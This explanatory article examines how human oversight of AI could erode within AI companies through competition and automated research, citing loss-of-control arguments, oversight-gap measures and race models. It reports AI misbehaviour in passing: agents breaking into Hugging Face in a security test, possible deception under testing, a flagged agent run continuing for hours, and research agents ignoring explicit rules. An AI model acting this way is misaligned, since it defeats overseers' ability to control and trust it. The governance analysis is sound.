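# How human oversight of AI can erode: competition, internal deployment and automated research

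## What does it mean for human oversight to erode from within?

Human oversight of AI is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does. A programmer who reads AI-written code before merging it exercises oversight, and so does a regulator who can order a model off the market. Companies that build advanced AI now use it for much of their own research and engineering. As a result, the technology that overseers watch also changes how much they have to read and what their employers gain by keeping them. Endogenous erosion, or erosion from within, is the weakening of oversight by the process it is meant to govern.

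The idea of erosion from within is part of a dispute about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems with major effects. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, and includes only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

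The basic argument is that developers cannot yet reliably train a system to pursue the goals they intend, and a capable system with some other goal has a reason to avoid correction, which would keep it from that goal. If such systems come to outperform people at most tasks and run in very large numbers, people may be unable to correct them. Christiano (2026) gives a recent version of this argument in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training language models and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more reserved, finding the evidence still insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities would grow into such a risk.

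The argument covers a system, its goals and its abilities, but leaves out the company that grants the system its permissions, the engineer who reviews its work and the court that can award damages when it does harm. Critics regard this as a serious omission, most prominently the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, a polemic from September 2026, makes the complaint political, arguing that talk about what AI might decide by itself draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do with it now. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint from the perspective of safety engineering. It observes that most existing frameworks focus on dangers inside the model, although other safety-critical industries learned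 long ago that hazards can arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed.

The reply accepts that organisations belong in the analysis, but adds that the pressures on them do too, and that AI is one of those pressures. The journalist Kelsey Piper published *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) in September 2026, two months after AI agents in an OpenAI security test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The article describes how OpenAI and Anthropic intend to reduce human supervision by handing as much research as possible to AI, until people mostly read AI-written reports on experiments that AI ran and try to check that the work is still on course. People have too little attention to supervise the number of agents the companies hope to run. Piper imagines a head of research who has barely finished one report on a new generation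 of models when the next one arrives.

Her title makes a stronger claim than the reply needs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies wanting to turn governance over to AI. He adds that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision (statement reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Being Against Handoverism*, 2026). She is also imprecise about dates, writing that the plan is for "next spring" but quoting an OpenAI target of March 2028 for an automated researcher. Neither point affects the mechanism, because a company can sincerely want oversight and still gradually lose it through a series of savings that each seem reasonable.

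### Exogenous and endogenous

Economists call a shock exogenous if it comes from outside a system, as a storm or an earthquake does when it shakes a bridge, and endogenous if the system generates and amplifies it. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) illustrates an endogenous shock with London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened on 10 June 2000 and within moments swayed so badly that some people clung to the rails. Every walker pushes slightly sideways with each step, and in a random crowd the pushes cancel out. But once a gust had moved the deck a little, everybody shifted their footing at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed the deck further and made them shift harder. Danielsson and Shin point out that the chance of a thousand people falling into step would be close to zero if their steps were independent, but is close to one with this feedback.

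Oversight of AI can weaken for reasons unrelated to AI, as when a government closes an AI safety office because tax revenue has fallen. It erodes from within when AI itself is the cause. For example, a company's coding model might become so fast that waiting for reviewers takes up most of the working day, so managers let more changes through unread. Those changes then help to build a faster model, which makes the remaining waits harder to justify.

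Carlucci and colleagues describe how oversight might erode in a company that starts with sound safeguards. Over weeks and months, staff grant exceptions to permissions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They leave the review requirements unchanged while the number of code changes multiplies. Each decision is sensible by itself, but the same pressures, such as productivity and weariness with false alarms, push them all in the same direction, so layers of protection that should back each other up weaken together. This is called "correlated control drift". It is still a hypothesis. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic company from public documents and say that they have not confirmed the drift in practice.

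Unlike the bridge's movement, which everyone on the deck could feel, the erosion of oversight can be hard to notice. A queue of approvals looks much the same whether or not anyone reads them carefully.

### The reply in five premises

Written out, the reply runs as follows. After each premise stands the later question that tests it.

1. Human checks cost time or money. (*Why does human checking become costly, and what happens to the people who do it?*)
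2. Rivals, budgets and the prospect of faster research reward developers for removing checks. (*When does competition lead developers to cut human checks?* and *How far has AI research already moved from people to AI?*)
3. People who stop checking lose the ability to check. (*Why does human checking become costly, and what happens to the people who do it?*)
4. Repairing a check takes longer than removing it. (*Do accidents, courts and laws restore checks fast enough?*)
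5. So the safeguards of today are weak evidence about the safeguards of later years. (*Does the reply succeed against the critics?*)

Hardly anyone disputes that human checks slow research down, but it is less obvious how strongly this pushes companies to remove them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slowest stage limits a process. If human steps take up a fraction *h* of the time a research project used to need, and AI makes all the other steps almost instantaneous, the project can run at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. Cutting the human share from 20% to 10% raises that limit from 5 to 10 times the original speed, and cutting it from 2% to 1% raises it from 50 to 100 times. The fewer human steps remain, the more speed a company gains by removing another.

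That result depends on everything else being nearly instantaneous, but some steps are slow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a large model can take three months or more. Two days of human deliberation before such a training run would barely slow the company, but two days over every small code change would slow it severely. On this reasoning, companies would drop human checks on routine work first and human sign-off on big decisions last. The public record is consistent with this. Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover into work, review and decisions, and find that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

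Some people who build AI systems share the concern about lost ability. The article on an intelligence explosion, whose co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, warns that if people take less part in AI research, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems.

The premise that repair is slow has the least support so far. It is intuitively plausible, because a manager can waive a review requirement in an afternoon, but a new reviewer has to learn the code first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) suggests two months as a reasonable time for a team to regain its understanding of an important system after the expert on it leaves, but this is a proposed deadline rather than a measured recovery time. The premise matters because if an accident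 or a lawsuit brings a lapsed check back within weeks, the erosion corrects itself, and a good safety record today is some evidence of future safety.

The fifth line is a claim about evidence, not a prediction that later safeguards will fail. When engineers tested the Millennium Bridge after its closure, the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the deck, then grew sharply when ten more were added. Someone who had watched a hundred people cross comfortably would have learned very little about how the bridge would behave with 170. It is unknown whether oversight has any such threshold.

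Even if all five lines hold, they don't show that humans would lose control of AI. Weaker oversight might lead only to buggy software and some expensive recalls, so *Would weaker oversight lead to a lasting loss of control?* is a separate question.

### Approving, monitoring, auditing, stopping

"Removing a check" is ambiguous, because people oversee AI in several ways. The strictest is approval of each action, or "human in the loop", where the system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree before taking it. Monitoring is looser. The system acts freely while people, or other AI systems that report to people, watch it and step in when something looks wrong. Auditing happens afterwards, when an examiner, ideally an independent one, reviews finished work or a company's procedures in depth, usually by taking a sample. The power to stop is the authority and the technical means to halt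 a run or withdraw a model.

A company can give up one of these and keep the rest, and the trade is not always a bad one. A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands a day soon clicks yes to all of them, and a good monitor with a person behind it may catch more. So an end to human-in-the-loop approval does not by itself show that oversight has eroded. How far the substitution can go when the monitor is itself an AI is the matter of *If AI does the checking, is oversight lost or kept?*

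Strength in one form of oversight also does not guarantee strength in another. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, long enough for an agent to do a lot. For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues include timing in their definition of control, which is the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt what AI does to a company's systems before serious harm results. They checked AI developers' published safety frameworks for who holds which power, and found a named authority for expanding a model's deployment early but none for cutting it back. They add that the companies may well have such a person, but outsiders cannot tell.

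### The oversight gap

When some forms of oversight strengthen and others weaken, it is hard to say whether oversight as a whole has weakened. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for this. People have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the research needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. A company may leave some of its capacity unused to save money, so it can achieve less oversight than its capacity allows. The *oversight gap* is the demand minus the oversight achieved.

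That definition doesn't include the number of reviewers, so the gap can widen even if none are dismissed. For example, if ten reviewers can each carefully read 1,000 lines of code a day and the company's programmers write 10,000, the gap is zero. If AI tools then triple the output, 20,000 lines a day go without a careful reading, even though all ten reviewers still have their jobs and work as hard as before. If the company requires approval for every change, the reviewers will keep approving changes but read them less carefully.

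Chan and colleagues list other causes besides volume. Demand for oversight also rises if AI systems make more errors than people do, or if faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Capacity for oversight falls if researchers lose their hands-on knowledge of the code, or if the results become too strange to follow. They also list factors that could narrow the gap between demand and capacity. Researchers whom AI frees from routine coding could spend the time on checking. AI agents leave detailed logs and can work under continuous surveillance that human colleagues would not accept. Automated tools may reduce the work of review, and better models may make fewer mistakes. Piper writes that automating AI development will "necessarily" mean less human oversight, but on this analysis that is too strong, because the gap could widen or narrow and has to be measured.

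The most direct measure Chan and colleagues propose is a retrospective study in which a company samples AI-generated work and records what kind of human review each piece received, how many defects were found, and how long they took to surface. More frequent defects would suggest a wider gap. They rate the study's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in, say, a scientific paper.

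Bodkin and colleagues provide a rougher measure from open-source software. They examined code changes from 224 organisations with public AI projects, comparing early 2024 with the period up to June 2026. Among changes without detectable AI use, excluding accounts that submit code in bulk, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate for changes without detectable AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Multiplying the growth in code by the fall in comment rates suggests that reviewers may have written about as many comments in total as before, spread over far more code. This estimate is crude because the growth figure describes a typical contributor, while the comment rates pool all eligible changes. Comment rates could also have fallen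 because the code became cleaner or more repetitive, and public projects may differ from those inside a frontier company. Still, tracking only the share of changes reviewed by a person would have missed the fall in comments.

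## What do the critics say about institutions, and do they let them change?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case that people and organisations will keep control of AI. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people adapted. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. But they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that institutions can stop a capable system from gaining dangerous power. They focus mostly on how to prevent that, and much less on training powerful systems to have the right goals.

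Narayanan and Kapoor expect human oversight of AI to change a great deal, and they have a theory of why it will change without failing. The reply's charge that critics of this kind treat today's safeguards as permanent is therefore unfair to them. Their theory works better for some industries than others, and the companies that build AI are a hard case for it.

### How people keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human-in-the-loop approval usually destroys most of the benefit of automation, so either the person approves actions without really checking them or a less safe product wins the market. Defenders of the reply say much the same. This problem doesn't alarm Narayanan and Kapoor, because they regard approval of every action as an extreme form of oversight. They recommend audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, and permissions limited to what a task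 requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking what it did, much as factory work shifted from manual labour to running machines. They expect people to do this work at the boundaries between AI systems that perform different tasks. A company can save time by removing a boundary and letting AI do the larger job end to end, which they call an "ever-present temptation". But the larger job is harder to follow and control, and they expect the resulting risks to act as a "natural check" on handing over too much. They think market forces will be the main reason companies keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation should add to the pressure.

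They also expect organisations to give AI systems authority gradually, looking for reliable performance where less is at stake before letting them make consequential decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

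### When errors bring the checks back

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies a self-correcting loop in which a company removes an oversight check, the additional errors cost it money, and it restores the check. This loop can keep oversight fairly steady as long as the errors are visible and the company pays for them.

Suppose a review team costs a company $1 million a year and prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 2% chance of happening each year and would do $100 million of damage. Without the team, the expected damage is $2 million a year, so a company that pays for all the damage keeps the team. If three quarters of the damage falls on other people, the company expects to lose only $500,000 a year and saves money by dismissing the team.

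Narayanan and Kapoor call races to the bottom, in which competitors undercut one another on safety, extremely common, with examples from steamboats to meatpacking. They attribute these races to companies pushing the costs of poor safety onto others. Regulation can make companies bear those costs through inspections, liability or safety labels, and once it does, they write, "the race goes away".

The company in the example also has to know that the risk is 2%. After a year without accidents, its managers might estimate it at 0.5%, and dismissing the reviewers would then seem sensible even if the company had to pay for all the damage. The managers may be right, since AI systems do become more reliable, but they could also be wrong for a long time before an accident exposed the mistake.

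Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe an industry where the loop failed. Social media companies use AI to recommend what each user sees, and TikTok's success put pressure on its competitors to rely more heavily on these systems. Critics blame them for many social harms, yet the market arguably did not steer companies towards the public good, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why transport has gone better. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, whereas researchers still dispute how social media feeds affect users. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

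They name other ways their optimism could prove wrong. A company might be so large that its failure devastates much of society, and its later bankruptcy would do little to make up for the damage. They also say AI might spread too quickly for regulators to act in time, although in 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

### An AI company as its own customer

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They also give little attention to what happens inside AI companies before a product exists. In their view, the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment, so they worry more about races to deploy applications than about races to develop better models. They expect AI research to become gradually more automated, and point out that AI developers already rely heavily on AI.

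A company that uses its own models for its research has deployed AI in a consequential task, even if it has sold nothing. This makes development and deployment harder to separate. Several of the brakes in the essay are weak in this setting.

One is the slow spread of new technology. In a hospital or a bank, a new AI model has little effect until somebody has built a product around it, staff have changed their habits and regulators have approved it. An AI company's engineers can start using a new model the day it is ready, and can build the tools they need themselves. A large part of AI research is software engineering. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe software engineering as the profession where AI's capabilities are furthest along, with exceptionally rapid adoption and very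 few regulatory barriers.

Market pressure still disciplines companies to some extent. When a company's agents write broken code, experiments fail and computing time is wasted, so the company has good reason to catch errors that slow its research. It has less reason to look for a flaw that leaves research running smoothly but makes a later model behave badly. By the time such a flaw shows, thousands of AI-written changes may separate cause from effect, so the source of the harm may be hard to trace, as it is with social media but not with a car crash.

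The robot that stole paperclips was easy to catch because it stole them openly. Earning trust in stages works less well if a system can behave differently when people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour. They treat this as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They may be right, but until someone solves the problem, a good record on small tasks is weaker evidence of how a system will behave on large ones.

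In the essay's policy section, Narayanan and Kapoor go further than in the rest of their argument and object to developers building "AI organizations", large groups of AI agents that work under the developer's control alongside ordinary organisations rather than inside them. They warn that such designs increase the risks developers want to reduce, because they give AI more autonomy, organisational ability and access to resources. They are criticising attempts to make AI safe by centralising control of it, but a company that runs its research through thousands of its own agents would be building something very similar.

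Narayanan and Kapoor also have not shown that races to develop models matter less than races to deploy them. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which they warn that automated AI research could speed progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories add that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Executives have an interest in blaming rivals for their own choices, so the statement is imperfect evidence of how strong the pressure is. But it concerns the race to develop models, to which Narayanan and Kapoor give less weight.

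### Can people keep up with what they check?

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident partly because they doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI as a tool. If they are right, control is much easier. Chess is an exception, because a human partner can do little better than defer to the engine. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, and believe that in many, chance prevents even an AI from doing much better than skilled people already do.

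To make the claim testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that better polling, for example, raises the limit on forecasting, but they expect well-trained teams to stay close to it.

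The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between AI bots and professional forecasters. The professionals clearly beat the bots in the early tournaments. These tournaments are only a partial test of the prediction, which is about geopolitics, because they also include questions on other subjects.

Even a tie between bots and professionals would not show whether people are already near the limit. The bots should catch up either way, then stop if people are near the limit or pass them if not, so only later results can settle the question.

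Forecasting is also an indirect test of oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that people are slow, but say that speed matters in few real-world tasks. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say narrow automatic tools can handle the fast parts while people keep control of the whole. But reviewers can fall behind even when no single decision is urgent. In the earlier example of an oversight gap, ten reviewers fell behind because the amount of code tripled. People could match AI at every judgement and still fail to keep up with the number of judgements.

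### A bottleneck can hold or give way

Some commentators argue that people will lose control because paying them to keep it costs too much. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this argument in the software essay. They divide a programmer's work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has compressed the writing, but deciding and delivering still need people who understand the system. They expect the job to become more like operating a crane, where the machine does the heavy lifting and a person controls it.

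Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found that AI agents increased the number of lines written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor take the difference as a strong sign that the pace still depends on human work. They are probably right, but the difference does not show how carefully people check each release. The figures also imply roughly six times as many lines written per release. Developers throw away much of what agents write, so the size of each release may have grown much less. Even so, a team could keep its release schedule while reading a smaller share of the code it ships.

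Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss reports of poorly supervised agents deleting databases as "man bites dog" stories, which make the news because such carelessness is unusual. They have a point, but a deleted database attracts attention that a careless approval does not, so the news is a poor guide to how common carelessness is. They also concede that a rise in poorly supervised, high-stakes uses of AI cannot currently be detected, and call this one of today's most critical data gaps. The fall in review comments that Bodkin and colleagues measured in open-source projects is the kind of evidence needed, though it comes from public code and does not isolate high-stakes work.

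The natural check also depends on AI making mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that today's AI is so unreliable that shipping important code without fully testing and understanding it would threaten a company's survival. Narayanan presented measurements that support this in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), his July keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning. He and his colleagues tested models that three leading companies released over about two years, measuring properties such as consistency and the ability to recognise their own failures. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

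If reliability catches up, companies will have less commercial reason to keep people involved, just as they become willing to give AI more important work. For many tasks that would be good, because fewer errors mean less need for oversight. The danger is rare or hidden failures, which are hard to predict from a record of ordinary reliability.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also tested how much AI research still needs people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they and their co-authors gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both.

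In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day. When automated reviews pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. They also ignored explicit rules about how to divide their time and how long the paper could be. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs but describes the findings as tentative. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that AI had written the submissions. Still, the findings suggest that in mid-2026, removing human judgement from open-ended projects would have lowered the quality of a company's research. That is a commercial reason to keep researchers, although a company could keep them to choose research directions while dropping their checks on the engineering.

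Narayanan and Kapoor use Amdahl's law to argue that such bottlenecks, if they are hard to remove, would allow only a small overall speed-up. Pistillo and colleagues use it to show how much a company gains by removing the remaining human steps. Both apply the same arithmetic, so their disagreement is about what the slow steps consist of. Companies cannot eliminate the months that a large training run takes, or experiments that need real-world data, but they can eliminate review meetings. Human checks therefore limit the speed of AI research only while companies choose to keep them.

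### From prediction to choice

Since 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor have put more weight on that choice. They had always described their view as a recommendation as well as a forecast. In the September 2025 guide, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the systems, so better system design cannot remove them. They add that controlling AI without solving alignment (giving it the right goals) does not "even seem particularly hard". In the June 2026 essay on software, they argue that society can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy even if the technical barriers disappear. A month later, Narayanan told an audience in Seoul that keeping AI from running companies will take policy and politics, and that "it's going to be hard".

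These statements can all be true, because the techniques for controlling AI may be fairly simple even if persuading every company to use them is difficult. The reply is about the difficulty of persuading companies, and on that the two sides have moved closer together. In the same keynote, Narayanan warned researchers against using agents as black boxes, which he thinks would lead people to give up control gradually. He also described a "dependence spiral", in which people hand AI the tasks they have not yet mastered and then lose what little skill they had. Narayanan is the reply's most prominent opponent, but here he puts forward its third premise, that people who stop checking lose the ability to check. However, he offers it as advice to individuals and has not used it to explain how companies behave.

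The two make their largest concessions in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a statement from November 2025. They wrote it with their main opponents, who had published the scenario *AI 2027* that April. In that scenario, AI progress accelerates rapidly once AI automates AI research. Both groups agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, among which they include technology companies, data centres and nuclear weapons.

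Kapoor and colleagues also agree that rapid improvement in AI inside a company would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if it happened in secret. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise mainly at deployment, since secret progress happens before the public sees it. They propose getting information out of companies quickly through independent audits, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Outside institutions could then act on internal work, about which they currently have little information.

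Narayanan and Kapoor both say what would count against their view. They write in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively. In the joint statement they agree that their framework will have failed if, within a decade, companies develop and deploy AI that can do virtually everything the best people can. They still doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because drug trials, regulation and the need for real-world experience would still slow things down. Those obstacles slow AI's effects on the wider economy, but a laboratory can lose oversight of its AI without any drug trial taking place, so they would not necessarily slow that loss.

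Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more pessimistic about regulation, which is supposed to end races to the bottom when markets do not. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of AI's economic effects but wants extraordinary government powers to deal with its dangers. They replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which is mainly about misuse. They prefer ordinary policymaking, but admit that the United States is bad at it after decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the argument support. Their case for improving government is reasonable, but by their own account an important part of the mechanism that restores oversight was not working well at the federal level.

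### Fixed, self-correcting or modelled

The critics treat oversight as something that can change. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that it mostly corrects itself, through the market when errors are visible and through regulation when companies can push the costs onto others. By 2026 they rely more openly on people deciding to keep oversight.

Other critics who start from institutions reach different conclusions. Carlucci and colleagues also look for danger in the organisation around the model, but in the correlated control drift they describe, a visible error may not arrive in time to reverse the lapses. They come closest to modelling how institutions change, because they describe what pushes a company from one state to the next, but their account is still a hypothesis. The Contrarian's polemic is about the choices AI developers are making now. If those choices are the main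 danger, oversight can change but does not correct itself, and it depends on who can constrain the companies.

Whether a company corrects itself or drifts depends largely on how quickly it drops checks and how quickly anyone notices the resulting errors. Suppose it drops one check every three months, and each dropped check takes a year to cause a noticeable error. By the time the first error appears, the company has already dropped three more checks, whose effects haven't yet shown. If errors appeared within a week, it might never have dropped the second check. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate either speed for AI companies, and neither do Carlucci and colleagues.

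## When does competition lead developers to cut human checks?

Dropping a check saves a company time whether or not it has rivals, but if it does, the time saved may also decide who is first to a valuable product. Researchers have studied this pressure mainly with race models, simplified games in which developers trade safety against speed. Safety in these models covers every kind of precaution, such as security, testing and alignment research, and none of the models includes human reviewers. The models can therefore show when competition makes caution a disadvantage, but not whether companies would respond by cutting human oversight in particular.

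### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents an influential early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill and resources, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ. The team chooses only its level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

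The winner's precautions then determine the probability *s* that its project succeeds. With probability 1 − *s*, the project causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

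Suppose that *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain shrinks as safety falls, because there is less point in winning a race that will probably end in disaster. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which happens at

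*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ is 2. At that value, the best possible team's lead over the worst is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
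| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When all capabilities are public, the closer the runner-up is, the more the leader has to cut precautions to stay in front.

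More knowledge or more teams can also lower the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and a μ of only 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if everything is public. With the same enmity, a μ of 5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

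### When racing leaves safety alone

Two entries in the table are zero. The two teams in the top row are as hostile to each other as the model allows, but they still take full precautions, because cutting corners gains them too little compared with how much their abilities may differ by chance. So a race doesn't have to reduce safety, and the later models add other conditions that affect whether it does.

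One factor is luck. In the original model the highest score always wins, but in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the weaker side win sometimes. They call a race decisive if a small lead almost guarantees victory. If one of two equal rivals cuts its safety by 0.1 in a race with low decisiveness (a value of 1 in their formula), its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52%, a small gain for the added risk of disaster. At a value of 50, its chance rises to over 99%. In most cases, risk grows with decisiveness. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive.

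Emery-Xu and colleagues had states and military technology in mind, but the question applies to companies too. A company that releases a model a month after its rival can still sell it, so competition for customers may not be very decisive. A race to automate AI research could be much more decisive if the leader's AI then helped it pull further ahead.

A developer's position in the race matters too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which also models states, finds that a laggard waits instead of using a risky technology if it has little capability or is only moderately hostile to the leader. A laggard is more dangerous when it is both strongly hostile and close enough to have a chance of winning.

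*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds the length of the race as a factor. Developers in its model choose between safe and unsafe development and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Unsafe development is faster, for example 1.5 times as fast, but risks a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. In a short race for a huge prize, developers who are all unsafe collect the prize 1.5 times as quickly but may lose it, so they would all do better by being safe if the risk of a setback is above 33%.

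Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. If it is safe, it shares the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it takes the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one. Before accounting for the risk, an unsafe developer therefore wins three times as much on average, 1.5 times as fast, so safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers end up unsafe although all of them would prefer a safe race. Below 33%, they are better off taking the risk, but Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff to developers, so this result doesn't justify endangering anyone else. In long races, where developers earn more along the way than from the final prize, safe strategies do better if setbacks or detection are likely enough.

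Fear of a common disaster can also restrain companies without any law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and by 4% if both kept pace with safety knowledge. Keeping pace lowers growth by 6 percentage points, so both firms are better off doing so if the risk from racing is equivalent to more than 6% a year.

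Even then, each firm may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low and only pacing is when it is high. In between, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which is one reason to care about what companies do with models before release.

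In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work as well as people. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

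All these results depend on quantities that nobody has measured for AI companies, such as how decisive the race is and how much a given precaution slows development. The models show what would have to be true for competition to reduce safety, and they rule out the claim that it always does.

### An experiment in which competition never varied

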